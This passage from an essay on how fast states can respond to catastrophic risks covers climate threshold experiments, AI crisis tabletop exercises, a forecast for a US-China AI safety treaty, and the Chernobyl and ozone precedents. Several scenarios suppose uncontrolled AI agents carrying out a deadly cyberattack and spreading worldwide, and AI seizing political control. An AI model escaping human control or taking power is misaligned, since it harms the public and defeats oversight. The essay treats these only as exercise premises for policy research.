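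Better science might narrow the range. Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how narrow it would have to be for groups to cooperate in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip was worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covered the 1-euro price only if *w* was 15.8 or less. They therefore expected groups to cooperate when the range was 145 to 155 but not when it was 140 to 160.

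| Possible threshold (chips) | Value of one more 1-euro chip to its buyer (euros) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the 140–160 condition, every group failed. The figures in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably describe the same groups and don't independently confirm the earlier results.

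How precisely players need to know the threshold depends on how much they stand to lose. By the same formula, if each player stood to lose at least 95 euros instead of 15, it would be worth buying another chip even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. A far worse disaster might keep a group cooperating despite a lot of uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test losses of that size, and a group could still fail, because no player would gain by buying expensive chips if nobody else bought any.

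The players at least knew the range and that every number in it was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier studies treated uncertainty as a known probability in this way. Governments often don't know the probabilities. The paper also describes experiments in which people share a resource of unknown size. The less certain they are about its size, the more likely they are to overestimate it and take too much.

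Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of an uncertain threshold isn't enough to stop countries from leaving the work to others. They recommend agreements that give countries reasons to join, such as trade restrictions on those that stay out.

### Early payments and promises

The chip games had one round of purchases, so they can't show whether the timing of payments matters. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues used Milinski's ten-round game, with a 50 per cent risk of losing everything, in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011). A computer made the players' contributions in the first three rounds.

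In half the groups, the computer took 2 euros a round from everybody. In the others, it took 4 euros a round from three players and nothing from the other three. The "rich" players started round 4 with 40 euros and the "poor" with 28. Every group had 36 euros in the account at that point and had to raise another 84.

Half of the groups of each kind could also make pledges, once before round 4 and again after round 7. These weren't binding.

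| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges seem to have helped the unequal groups most. Two of ten succeeded without pledges and six of ten with them, but with so few groups, even that difference could be due to chance.

Inequality made the game harder because equal payments no longer benefited everyone. If all six players gave 2 euros in each remaining round, each rich player kept 26 euros and each poor player kept 14. If nobody gave anything more, the rich kept an average of 20 and the poor an average of 14. But if each rich player gave 20 euros over the remaining rounds and each poor player gave 8, the group reached the target and everybody kept 20.

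Successful groups moved close to this division, even when they couldn't make pledges. Players still disagreed about whether it was fair. Among the poor, 90 per cent thought the rich should give more, but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed. Arguments over who should pay also prolong the delay in Alesina and Drazen's model.

Groups that succeeded had paid more from the beginning. Their members gave an average of 1.92 euros in round 4, compared with 1.25 in groups that failed. Among the rich players in unequal groups, the averages were 3.17 and 2.06. This doesn't prove that early payments caused the success, because generous groups would both pay early and be more likely to reach the target. But the players could see each other's payments, so early payments gave the others reason to think their own money wouldn't be wasted.

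*Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* mathematically models the same kind of game, and its title states its conclusion.

Five of the ten groups with equal players and no pledges succeeded, compared with one of ten in Milinski's original experiment at the same 50 per cent risk. One explanation is that the computer had already paid 36 euros on their behalf. The players could not get that money back, and paying the rest left them with 20 euros each, compared with an average of 17 if they gave nothing more. The comparison is rough because the two experiments involved different students, but it suggests that early work can make it easier to persuade people to do the rest.

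Talking can also help a group that has fallen behind. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell each other how they felt and how they thought the game was going. Cooperative players who could do this were better at keeping up their payments when the group was short of money and nearing failure. Communication made no difference to committed free riders.

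### A warning halfway through

In the experiments on uncertainty so far, players learned nothing new about the danger between the start of the game and their decisions. In practice, evidence about a danger may improve while states are negotiating. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a group that starts with poor information can still succeed if that information improves late.

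In an experiment in Australia, 240 people played in 40 groups of six, and each player started with 40 dollars. In each of ten rounds, players contributed 0, 2 or 4 dollars. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of whatever they had left. Ten groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, while the others knew only that it was between 0 and 240 dollars.

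Twenty of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning before round 6. It narrowed the range to 84–156 dollars for ten of them and to 108–132 dollars for the other ten. All 40 groups then made new pledges and played the last five rounds.

| What the group knew | Average total raised (dollars) | Groups that raised at least 120 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 120 from the start | 119 | 9 of 10 |
| 0–240 throughout | 101 | 3 of 10 |
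| 0–240, then 84–156 | 109 | 4 of 10 |
| 0–240, then 108–132 | 124 | 7 of 10 |

The vague warning had little effect. Groups given the precise warning paid significantly more in the second half of the game than groups with no warning. The rise from three successes to seven was not statistically significant.

Even among the ten groups with the precise warning, only two raised the 132 dollars, or 22 per player, needed to make themselves completely safe.

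The precise warning, which put the threshold within 10 per cent of 120 dollars, increased contributions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the players knew the threshold to within 7 per cent, but every group failed. The two games have different payoffs, so neither gives a general figure for how accurate a warning must be.

The timing of the warning also favored the players. Six players could still raise 120 dollars in the last five rounds, so even a group that had paid nothing could reach the average threshold. If the warning had come just before round 9, they could have raised only 48 dollars. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about the climate, that countries may have few ways left to act on a reliable signal by the time it arrives.

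An earlier deadline might get people to start sooner. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment by Milinski's team, in which groups had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game. Their payments rose towards the middle, dropped sharply, and then rose again. These groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target.

All these games leave out most of what takes time in a real response. A contribution counts as soon as a player makes it, whereas a government that promises inspections still has to pass laws and hire inspectors. Players also have no parliament to persuade. The games can therefore show whether people are willing to pay before a deadline, but ten rounds in a laboratory don't correspond to any particular number of months. The stakes are also small, because students can lose only the money the experimenters gave them at the start of the session.

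AI agents could play these games thousands of times, so researchers could test many more combinations of threshold, loss and deadline. But the agents would be poor substitutes for governments. A language model may have been trained on accounts of the experiments and simply reproduce the published results, and it has no money of its own to lose. Its choices would be better evidence of how AI agents might behave if states or companies used them to negotiate.

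### Acting out a crisis

Crisis exercises involve more realistic decisions than laboratory games and often more experienced players, but they provide much weaker statistical evidence. The tabletop game Intelligence Rising simulates a race to develop advanced AI. Participants play the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and can make deals with each other. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play. They based these lessons on their experience of running the games, not on controlled experiments that varied one condition at a time.

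RAND, a US research organisation, runs shorter, two-hour exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and said their purpose was preparedness, not prediction. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

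*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these runs. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The players acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council. They first had to respond to a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

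In all four runs, the players said they would need international cooperation, including with China. They also thought it would be hard to arrange in the time available. They wanted a plan for moving quickly and a private channel to Beijing that both governments had set up beforehand.

The players had to know who was responsible for the attack before they could cooperate with anyone. If China had launched it, they would have treated it as an act of war and prepared to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had caused it, they would have wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately. They couldn't do both. Bostrom's account of the response begins with explaining the danger to others, but in this scenario the government spent part of its time working out what the danger was.

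The players wanted to cooperate, but these runs couldn't have produced an agreement because everyone at the table belonged to the same government and nobody played China. A Chinese team might have refused, demanded something in return, or suspected a trick. The exercise therefore doesn't measure how often cooperation would succeed or how long a deal would take.

Another RAND scenario shows that a short deadline can also turn people against cooperation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players learned that China planned to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had already reached AGI and asked the government for support.

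Players who worried most about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The players had all heard the same briefing but disagreed about which danger was more urgent.

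RAND's largest published set of exercises is about a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to design, while several states and other groups try to obtain similar weapons. The capability players most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would give governments more time to respond, but they would still need to agree on how to use that time. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

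European officials ran into similar problems. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played the cabinet of a government that had backed FlowGPT, an AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival company released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

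The officials lost time because they had no agreed point at which a series of attacks became a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing before discussing what to do. They also had no independent way to evaluate the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

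The officials' judgment about negotiations is informed opinion, and it depends partly on the script. The scenario's writer decides how much time passes between scenes, and a slower crisis might have left room for a deal. The exercises also make responding look easier than it is, because they end when the players choose a course of action, and nobody has to carry it out.

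## How long past agreements took, and forecasts based on them

Unlike crisis exercises, real agreements leave dates behind, so researchers can time them. There are four stages to measure:

- from the first written proposal to formal talks;
- from formal talks to signature;
- from signature to entry into force;
- from entry into force to working measures.

Most of the figures cover the second or third stage, or combine the first two. Hardly any cover the fourth. The figures also leave out the time it takes to persuade governments that there is a danger, which comes first in Bostrom's account.

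Scholars long had very little data on how states negotiate multilateral agreements, so Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a database of 170 agreements. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that the length of the talks depended partly on whether a state or a non-state organisation had made the first proposal. These data were later used to forecast how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to AI.

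### A forecast from five groups of agreements

Oliver Guest of the think tank Rethink Priorities made the forecast in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023). He imagined an agreement called CHARTS, which would ban large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with harmful goals of its own. Chips would log their activity, inspectors would visit data centres, and members would stop selling AI chips to non-members.

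Guest counts time from what he calls a "risk awareness moment", after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. A warning shot or a gradual build-up of concern could bring it about. Guest thought CHARTS would require such a moment among policy elites, and probably the general public, in at least one of the two countries. That country's government could then offer the other something in return for joining.

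Guest estimated how long the agreement would take by averaging across five groups of past agreements, called reference classes, giving more weight to the groups he considered more relevant.

| Reference class | What the time covers | Mean (years) | Weight | Mean × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | Formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
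| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to safeguards in force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| The same, but only security agreements proposed by a great power | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
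| Total | | | 100% | 4.54 |

The weighted mean is about 4.5 years, but the five classes don't measure the same thing. The safeguards agreements, which let international inspectors check that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons, contribute two-fifths of the total. They are timed from when a country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its safeguards agreement is in force. Without this class, and with the other weights scaled up to 100 per cent, the mean drops to 3.3 years. But it is the only class timed past signature, and it concerns inspections, which CHARTS would also need.

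The last two classes come from Simonelli's data, and one is a subset of the other, so a single dataset gets half the weight. Guest recognised that such overlaps make the spread of durations look narrower than it is.

He then lowered the estimate, by judgement rather than formula, to about four years, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight. His main reason was that leaders who feared a catastrophe would hurry. Two considerations favoured a longer estimate: he counted from the risk awareness moment, probably some months before formal talks, and governments might stall while they learned which safety measures worked best.

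Guest also estimated the chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously, assuming that risk awareness moments had occurred in both countries and that campaigners were pushing hard for an agreement. He gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted from China and, if they did, a 70 per cent chance of serious talks with China. Multiplying the two gives 42 per cent, which he rounded to 40.

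He looked for data on how often proposed agreements get made but found none, so he could not check this against the historical record. He also assumed that serious talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe happened first or it became too late to prevent one.

### What makes talks longer

The best figures on negotiating times come from trade. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) timed 88 regional trade agreements from the announcement of talks to the announcement of a deal. The average was 28 months, but times varied widely.

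They also estimated that doubling the number of countries lowers the chance that unfinished talks will conclude at any given moment by about 36 per cent, and that including countries from more than one region roughly halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. How much the partners exported to each other made no measurable difference, so having more at stake didn't obviously speed up the talks.

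The world trade rounds follow a similar pattern. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. The later rounds also covered more subjects, so the number of countries can't explain all of the increase in length. The lengths themselves are uncertain. One table gives 22 months for the Dillon Round of the early 1960s, while another, in Moser and Rose's shorter article *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, gives 10.

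These results support Guest's preference for a small negotiation. He thought the easiest route would probably be for the United States to reach an informal understanding with its allies and then sign a treaty with China. He ranked second a deal between only the United States and China.

Agreements with no end date also tend to take longer to negotiate, as Fearon's model predicts. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those with no end date took twice as long as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. But governments may include end dates more often when the subject is easy, so adding one to a difficult treaty might save less time than this.

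### After the signatures

Guest thought it 70 per cent likely that, within six months of signature, either CHARTS would be fully in force or countries would mostly be following it informally. Most treaties take longer than that to enter into force.

The campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) compiled a list of 50 treaties, 29 of them about intellectual property. It calculates the time between signature and entry into force for 19 of the other 21. The list dates the landmine treaty's entry into force ten years too late. With that date corrected, the median delay for the 19 treaties is 1.8 years and the mean is 2.9. The intellectual property treaties took longer, with a median of 3.6 years.

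A treaty that needs many ratifications can still enter into force quickly. The UN climate convention needed 50 and entered into force in less than two years, whereas a 1961 convention on plant varieties needed only three and took nearly seven.

Governments can sometimes skip most of the wait between signing an agreement and bringing it into force. In January 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union extended a deal on fishing for king crab, and the extension took effect the same day, according to the IEADB, a database of international environmental agreements at the University of Oregon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, took 20 months to enter into force, and a convention on road traffic from the same year took eight and a half years. Guest thought there was at least a 40 per cent chance that an agreement like CHARTS would start out as something less formal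 than a treaty, which makes his forecast of six months more plausible. But an informal arrangement may be easier to abandon, and rivals who don't trust each other would still need inspections.

A crisis can speed up the signing of a treaty without speeding up its ratification. The UN adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in 1999. Elsig and Milewicz recount in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that the number of signatories rose from 42 to 131 in the three months after the attacks of September 2001. Ratification was then slow in many of those countries. Countries could sign quickly partly because diplomats had already written the text.

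Elsig and Milewicz attribute the gap between signing and ratification to the different people involved in each step. Diplomats who help draft a treaty want their governments to sign it, but they have little influence over whether parliaments approve it. In their study of 52 treaties, countries with larger diplomatic missions to the UN were more likely to sign, but no more likely to ratify. Security treaties did better than human rights treaties at both steps, but by less at ratification.

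The last stage, from entry into force to working measures, can be short if states prepare before the agreement takes effect. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. Its inspectors began work soon afterwards because a preparatory commission had already recruited and trained them. Measuring the response only up to signature would leave out more than four years.

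Some treaties enter into force and still change very little. Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, led a 2022 review of whether treaties work, which he summarised in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Trade and finance treaties were associated with progress towards their goals. The team found no such association for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and some of those may have done harm.

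The team also compared treaty designs and found that treaties with enforcement mechanisms worked better. It found no such link for provisions on complaints, oversight or transparency. This weakens the case for proposals that rely on inspections alone. If inspectors find a violation and the violator faces no consequences, other states learn that the agreement is failing but don't prevent the harm.

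Studies that measured effects from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman concludes that successful treaties work mainly through social pressure and shared norms. If so, some states may change their behaviour before a treaty binds them, and using the date of entry into force would overstate the response time. Many treaties had no measurable effect, so they have no date at which the response was complete.

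An average over so many subjects is a poor guide to any one treaty, and researchers disagree about what counts as success. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, some ask whether a treaty solved the problem that prompted it, while others look at its outputs or its wider effects. The same review reports one explanation that the European Community met its ozone targets quickly because its members already had similar interests.

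### Negotiations that never finished

Most averages of how long treaties take include only agreements that states completed. This survivorship bias makes agreement look quicker and more certain than it is.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, signed in 1996, has still not entered into force. An average of negotiating times counts it as a success because it was signed, while an average of times to entry into force leaves it out. If we added its 30-year wait so far to KEI's 19 treaties, the mean delay would rise from 2.9 years to 4.2. The median would hardly change, so it does not reflect the risk that a treaty might get stuck for decades.

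When KEI compiled its averages, it left out the treaties on its list that weren't in force, including a 1989 treaty on integrated circuits. Many agreements in the IEADB have a signature date but no date of entry into force. Some of these may have entered into force without the date being recorded, so counting every blank as a failure would be wrong too.

Talks that collapse before signature are harder to find. Konken (2021, *Choosing not to conclude*) searched press releases, archived websites and leaked diplomatic cables for every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement since 1980. Of the 68 attempts, 31 (46 per cent) had failed. The failed talks lasted 36.6 months on average, compared with 21.8 months for the others, two of which were still under way.

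The two governments spent 1,942 months negotiating, counting overlapping talks separately, and completed 35 agreements. That is one agreement for every 55 months of talks, more than twice the average length of the talks that didn't fail. A forecaster who looked only at the successes would miss this difference. The expected wait for an agreement would be 55 months if every negotiation had the same constant chance of success each month. That is a strong assumption, because some of the failed talks probably had no chance at all.

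Konken counted talks as failed if the parties hadn't met for 18 months and had no plans to meet within the next 12. Some talks recover from longer breaks. Canada and the European Free Trade Association reached an agreement despite a six-year pause in negotiations. But Canada negotiated with four Central American countries for 113 months before giving up on a joint deal and pursuing one with Honduras alone.

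Failure rates differ between subjects. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee, 2020) found that a third of the two countries' attempts at investment treaties failed, compared with half of their attempts at trade agreements. Military alliances are closer to the security problems that concern Bostrom. The political scientist Paul Poast collected a sample of alliance negotiations from 1815 to 1945, and half of them failed, according to *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of his book.

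All five of Guest's reference classes consist of agreements that states reached. If serious AI talks failed as often as the trade talks in Konken's data, Guest's 40 per cent chance of serious talks would mean about a 22 per cent chance of an agreement, even with unlimited time. That may be too pessimistic. Konken argues that governments now abandon trade talks more readily because tariffs are already low and they can do without another deal. They might try harder to avoid a catastrophe. But talks can fail even when governments are afraid, as they did when Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to form an alliance shortly before the Second World War.

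### Talks without a deadline

The averages could also overstate how long states need in an emergency, because most of these negotiations could have taken another year without terrible consequences.

Much of the time in a negotiation passes between meetings. Canada's trade negotiations averaged about seven rounds over three years, or one every five months. If the teams had met every month, they could have held seven rounds in about half a year, provided officials at home could answer their questions that quickly. States concluded two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, so negotiations can be far quicker than any of Guest's averages.

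But meeting more often doesn't resolve a dispute over who gives up what. In the war of attrition described earlier, an emergency could make states agree sooner, or its deadline could make them hold out. Moser and Rose didn't test the effect of deadlines, so their data can't show which effect is stronger. Guest's reduction from 4.5 years to 4 assumes that urgency helps only a little, after allowing for the reasons talks might slow down.

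### Whether four years would be soon enough

Guest estimated how long an agreement would take but not how much time there would be. A follow-up forecast from the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to estimate the time available and gave at least a 40 per cent chance that CHARTS could be working before it became useless.

A 2023 forecast first estimated when a risk awareness moment would occur among policy elites. It put the chance that one was already under way at 44 per cent for the United States and 57 per cent for China. It gave a 60 per cent chance of one by 2026 if none had happened yet. The first guess was that negotiations would then take one or two years, but the forecast used Guest's estimate of four because he had studied the question in more depth. Getting oversight to work would take another 6 to 12 months, or perhaps one to three months with enough preparation.

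The forecast compared this with the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The author thought CHARTS could become useless if AI stopped needing large numbers of chips, or if it took political control soon after becoming transformative. The earliest cut-off was the point when the economy might depend so heavily on AI that governments could no longer restrict it. The author gave this a 60 to 80 per cent chance of happening before transformative AI, and guessed that it would come about two years earlier.

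The forecast took its dates for transformative AI from a review of other predictions, whose median was 2045. The economic cut-off would then come in about 2043. A risk awareness moment in 2026 would lead to working oversight by about 2031, 12 years before the cut-off. The 40 per cent is the author's rough judgement, not a calculation from the separate estimates, and it allows for much earlier dates for transformative AI.

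In late 2026, a median of 2045 looks far too late, since AI has advanced quickly and many forecasters expect transformative systems within a few years. Suppose the risk awareness moment came in December 2026. On Guest's central estimate, the United States and China would sign at the end of 2030, and oversight would be working in the second half of 2031. That would be soon enough to stay ahead of the economic cut-off only if transformative AI arrived in the second half of 2033 or later. If the talks took only two years, at the fast end of Guest's range, transformative AI could arrive as early as the second half of 2031.

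Guest's four-year estimate could still be right, even though there was no treaty by December 2026. If the moment came in mid-2023, the estimate would put a signature in mid-2027. It is also hard to say whether the moment has come, because Guest defines it by what has become politically possible, and governments may not learn what is possible until one of them proposes something extreme.

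## Agreements reached soon after a danger became visible

Guest's four years is an average, and states have sometimes signed an agreement within months of a frightening event, as they did after the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Cuban missile crisis. They took a little over two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer. In each case, though, scientists or diplomats had already worked on the problem for years, so counting only from the event makes the response look faster than it was. Whether an agreement came in time also depends on which harm is considered, because a treaty signed after an accident can only help with later ones.

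### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government took two days to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. By then, other governments were detecting high radiation levels in their own countries.

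Five months after the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA's members adopted two treaties. The Early Notification Convention requires countries to warn each other about nuclear accidents, and the Assistance Convention sets out how they can request and provide help.

| Date | Event | Time from the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | IAEA makes a plan for helping members after a radiation accident | 27 years before |
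| 1967 | IAEA circulates model agreements on emergency help | 19 years before |
| March 1979 | Three Mile Island accident in the United States | 7 years before |
| 1984 and 1985 | IAEA publishes voluntary guidelines on help and on notification | 2 years and 1 year before |
| 26 April 1986 | Chernobyl accident | |
| 21 May 1986 | IAEA's board calls for two treaties | 25 days after |
| 21 July to 15 August 1986 | Government experts draft both texts | 12 to 16 weeks after |
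| 26 September 1986 | IAEA's members adopt the treaties | 5 months after |
| 27 October 1986 | Early Notification Convention enters into force | 6 months after |
| 26 February 1987 | Assistance Convention enters into force | 10 months after |

Experts from 62 states wrote the drafts in less than four weeks, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). They could build on the two sets of guidelines, which already covered which accidents to report, what information to share and how to arrange emergency help. The US General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a review of the international response, reports that the board wanted the experts to incorporate these guidelines.

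The idea of a treaty was much older. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the IAEA's work on emergency help back to 1959, and four Nordic countries signed an agreement with the agency in 1963. But an attempt at a wider treaty failed in the mid-1960s. After Three Mile Island, IAEA members again saw the benefits of a binding agreement but expected it to take a long time, so they wrote guidelines first. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) adds that members hoped to base a treaty on the guidelines later.

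From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried to persuade other countries to negotiate a treaty on emergency help after nuclear accidents. The General Accounting Office found that the effort failed partly because many governments thought a treaty would interfere with their own regulation of nuclear safety. The Chernobyl accident changed their minds. The earlier preparation explains why the drafting was so quick, but it had not been enough to start negotiations.

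The guidelines didn't make the Soviet Union report the accident promptly either. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the Soviets had helped draft the guidelines, but an IAEA official told the General Accounting Office that the Soviets hadn't taken an active part. When reporters asked what difference the new treaty would have made in April, IAEA director general Hans Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

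The experts finished their draft treaties ten days before Soviet specialists began explaining the Chernobyl accident at a meeting in late August. They could write them without knowing the cause of the accident because neighbouring countries need a warning whatever caused the release of radiation. To write a treaty on reactor design, they would have needed to know what had gone wrong.

They also made it easy for the treaties to enter into force. Each took effect 30 days after three states had consented to it, and a state could consent by signing if its own laws allowed that. States could also apply the treaties provisionally while they waited for their parliaments. A week after the adoption, Blix told members in the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986) that the agency already had an internal structure it could adapt to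 its new duties.

The duties were modest. Under the Early Notification Convention, a country must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and the release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. France and Italy worried that the country where the accident happened would decide what was significant, which could allow the same delay as before. The United States and others had opposed a numerical threshold because officials would have to calculate instantly with poor data.

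The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay in April on a failure to realise how bad the accident was or that contamination would cross the border. A government bound by the treaty could make the same mistake.

The treaty doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five declared nuclear powers promised to report them voluntarily. The Netherlands proposed that countries report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred this and similar proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

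The Assistance Convention requires even less. A country asked for help must promptly decide whether it can provide any, and on what terms, but it doesn't have to provide it. Countries could also help each other without a treaty. About four days after the accident, Soviet employees of the IAEA asked American colleagues where to buy a plastic film that would hold radioactive dust on the ground. The Americans gave them the address of a US company, and the Soviets reportedly bought the film.

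Countries lost little by accepting these duties, and each gained from its neighbours' promise to warn it, so in the bargaining models they had little reason to hold out. Getting the system to work properly took longer. In April 1987, when both treaties were in force, the IAEA's emergency unit had three people, and officials had no detailed information on how to carry out the treaties or what funding they would have. The agency has had an operations manual for the two treaties since 1989.

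Neither treaty made reactors safer. Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards with inspections, but the United States and many others considered safety a national responsibility. *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* (Cameron, 2009) concludes that the treaties show how determined states were to keep control of nuclear matters. The treaty on warnings took five months, but states did not adopt one on prevention, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994, eight years after the accident. The convention is fairly weak, relying mainly on general principles and on countries reviewing each other's reports.

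Every treaty came too late to help the people near Chernobyl. The two from 1986 were in force within a year and could reduce the harm from a later accident once it had begun, but they could not prevent one.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Other serious reactor accidents didn't lead to comparable treaties. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, but very little radioactive material escaped and none of it harmed another country, so governments could treat the accident as an American problem. The IAEA responded with the guidelines, a system for sharing incident reports, and teams of experts who would inspect a plant if its government invited them.

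The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 received the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, as Chernobyl had, and 160,000 people fled. IAEA members endorsed an action plan that September, about as quickly as they had adopted the treaties after Chernobyl in 1986, but the plan was voluntary. According to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*, Germany, France, Canada and several other countries were disappointed that it wasn't stricter, while the United States, India, China and Pakistan insisted that safety was a matter for national authorities.

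Switzerland then tried to strengthen the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It wanted new plants to meet the latest standards and owners of old ones to keep improving them. According to *Ten Years on from Fukushima (5/6)* (2021) by ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, the first Swiss proposals failed to win a consensus in 2012. Two years later, a revised amendment got the two-thirds majority needed to call a diplomatic conference. In February 2015, nearly four years after the accident, that conference adopted the principles as a declaration that isn't legally binding.

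The United States and Russia had opposed the amendment. According to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, many countries also feared the cost of upgrading old plants, and more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old.

This does not show that states had become slower since 1986, because by 2011 they already had treaties on warning and help and still had to settle the argument over safety standards that they had avoided after Chernobyl. Upgrades would cost some countries far more than others, and Alesina and Drazen's model predicts a long delay when a burden is so unequal.

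### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, before anyone had observed any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the layer, release chlorine and destroy ozone.

| Date | Event | Time from the report of the hole |
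|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | 11 years before |
| 1978 | United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | 7 years before |
| January 1982 | Governments begin negotiating a convention | 3 years before |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention | 2 months before |
| 16 May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | |
| December 1986 | Governments begin negotiating the Montreal Protocol | 19 months after |
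| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | 28 months after |
| 1 January 1989 | Montreal Protocol enters into force | 3 years 7 months after |
| June 1990 | Members agree to end CFC production and set up a fund | 5 years after |

The Vienna Convention committed states to research and cooperation but didn't limit CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, a use they had already restricted at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories were not fully using. Each proposal would have required more change from the other side. The two sides postponed the dispute by agreeing to negotiate a separate protocol, with 1987 as the target.

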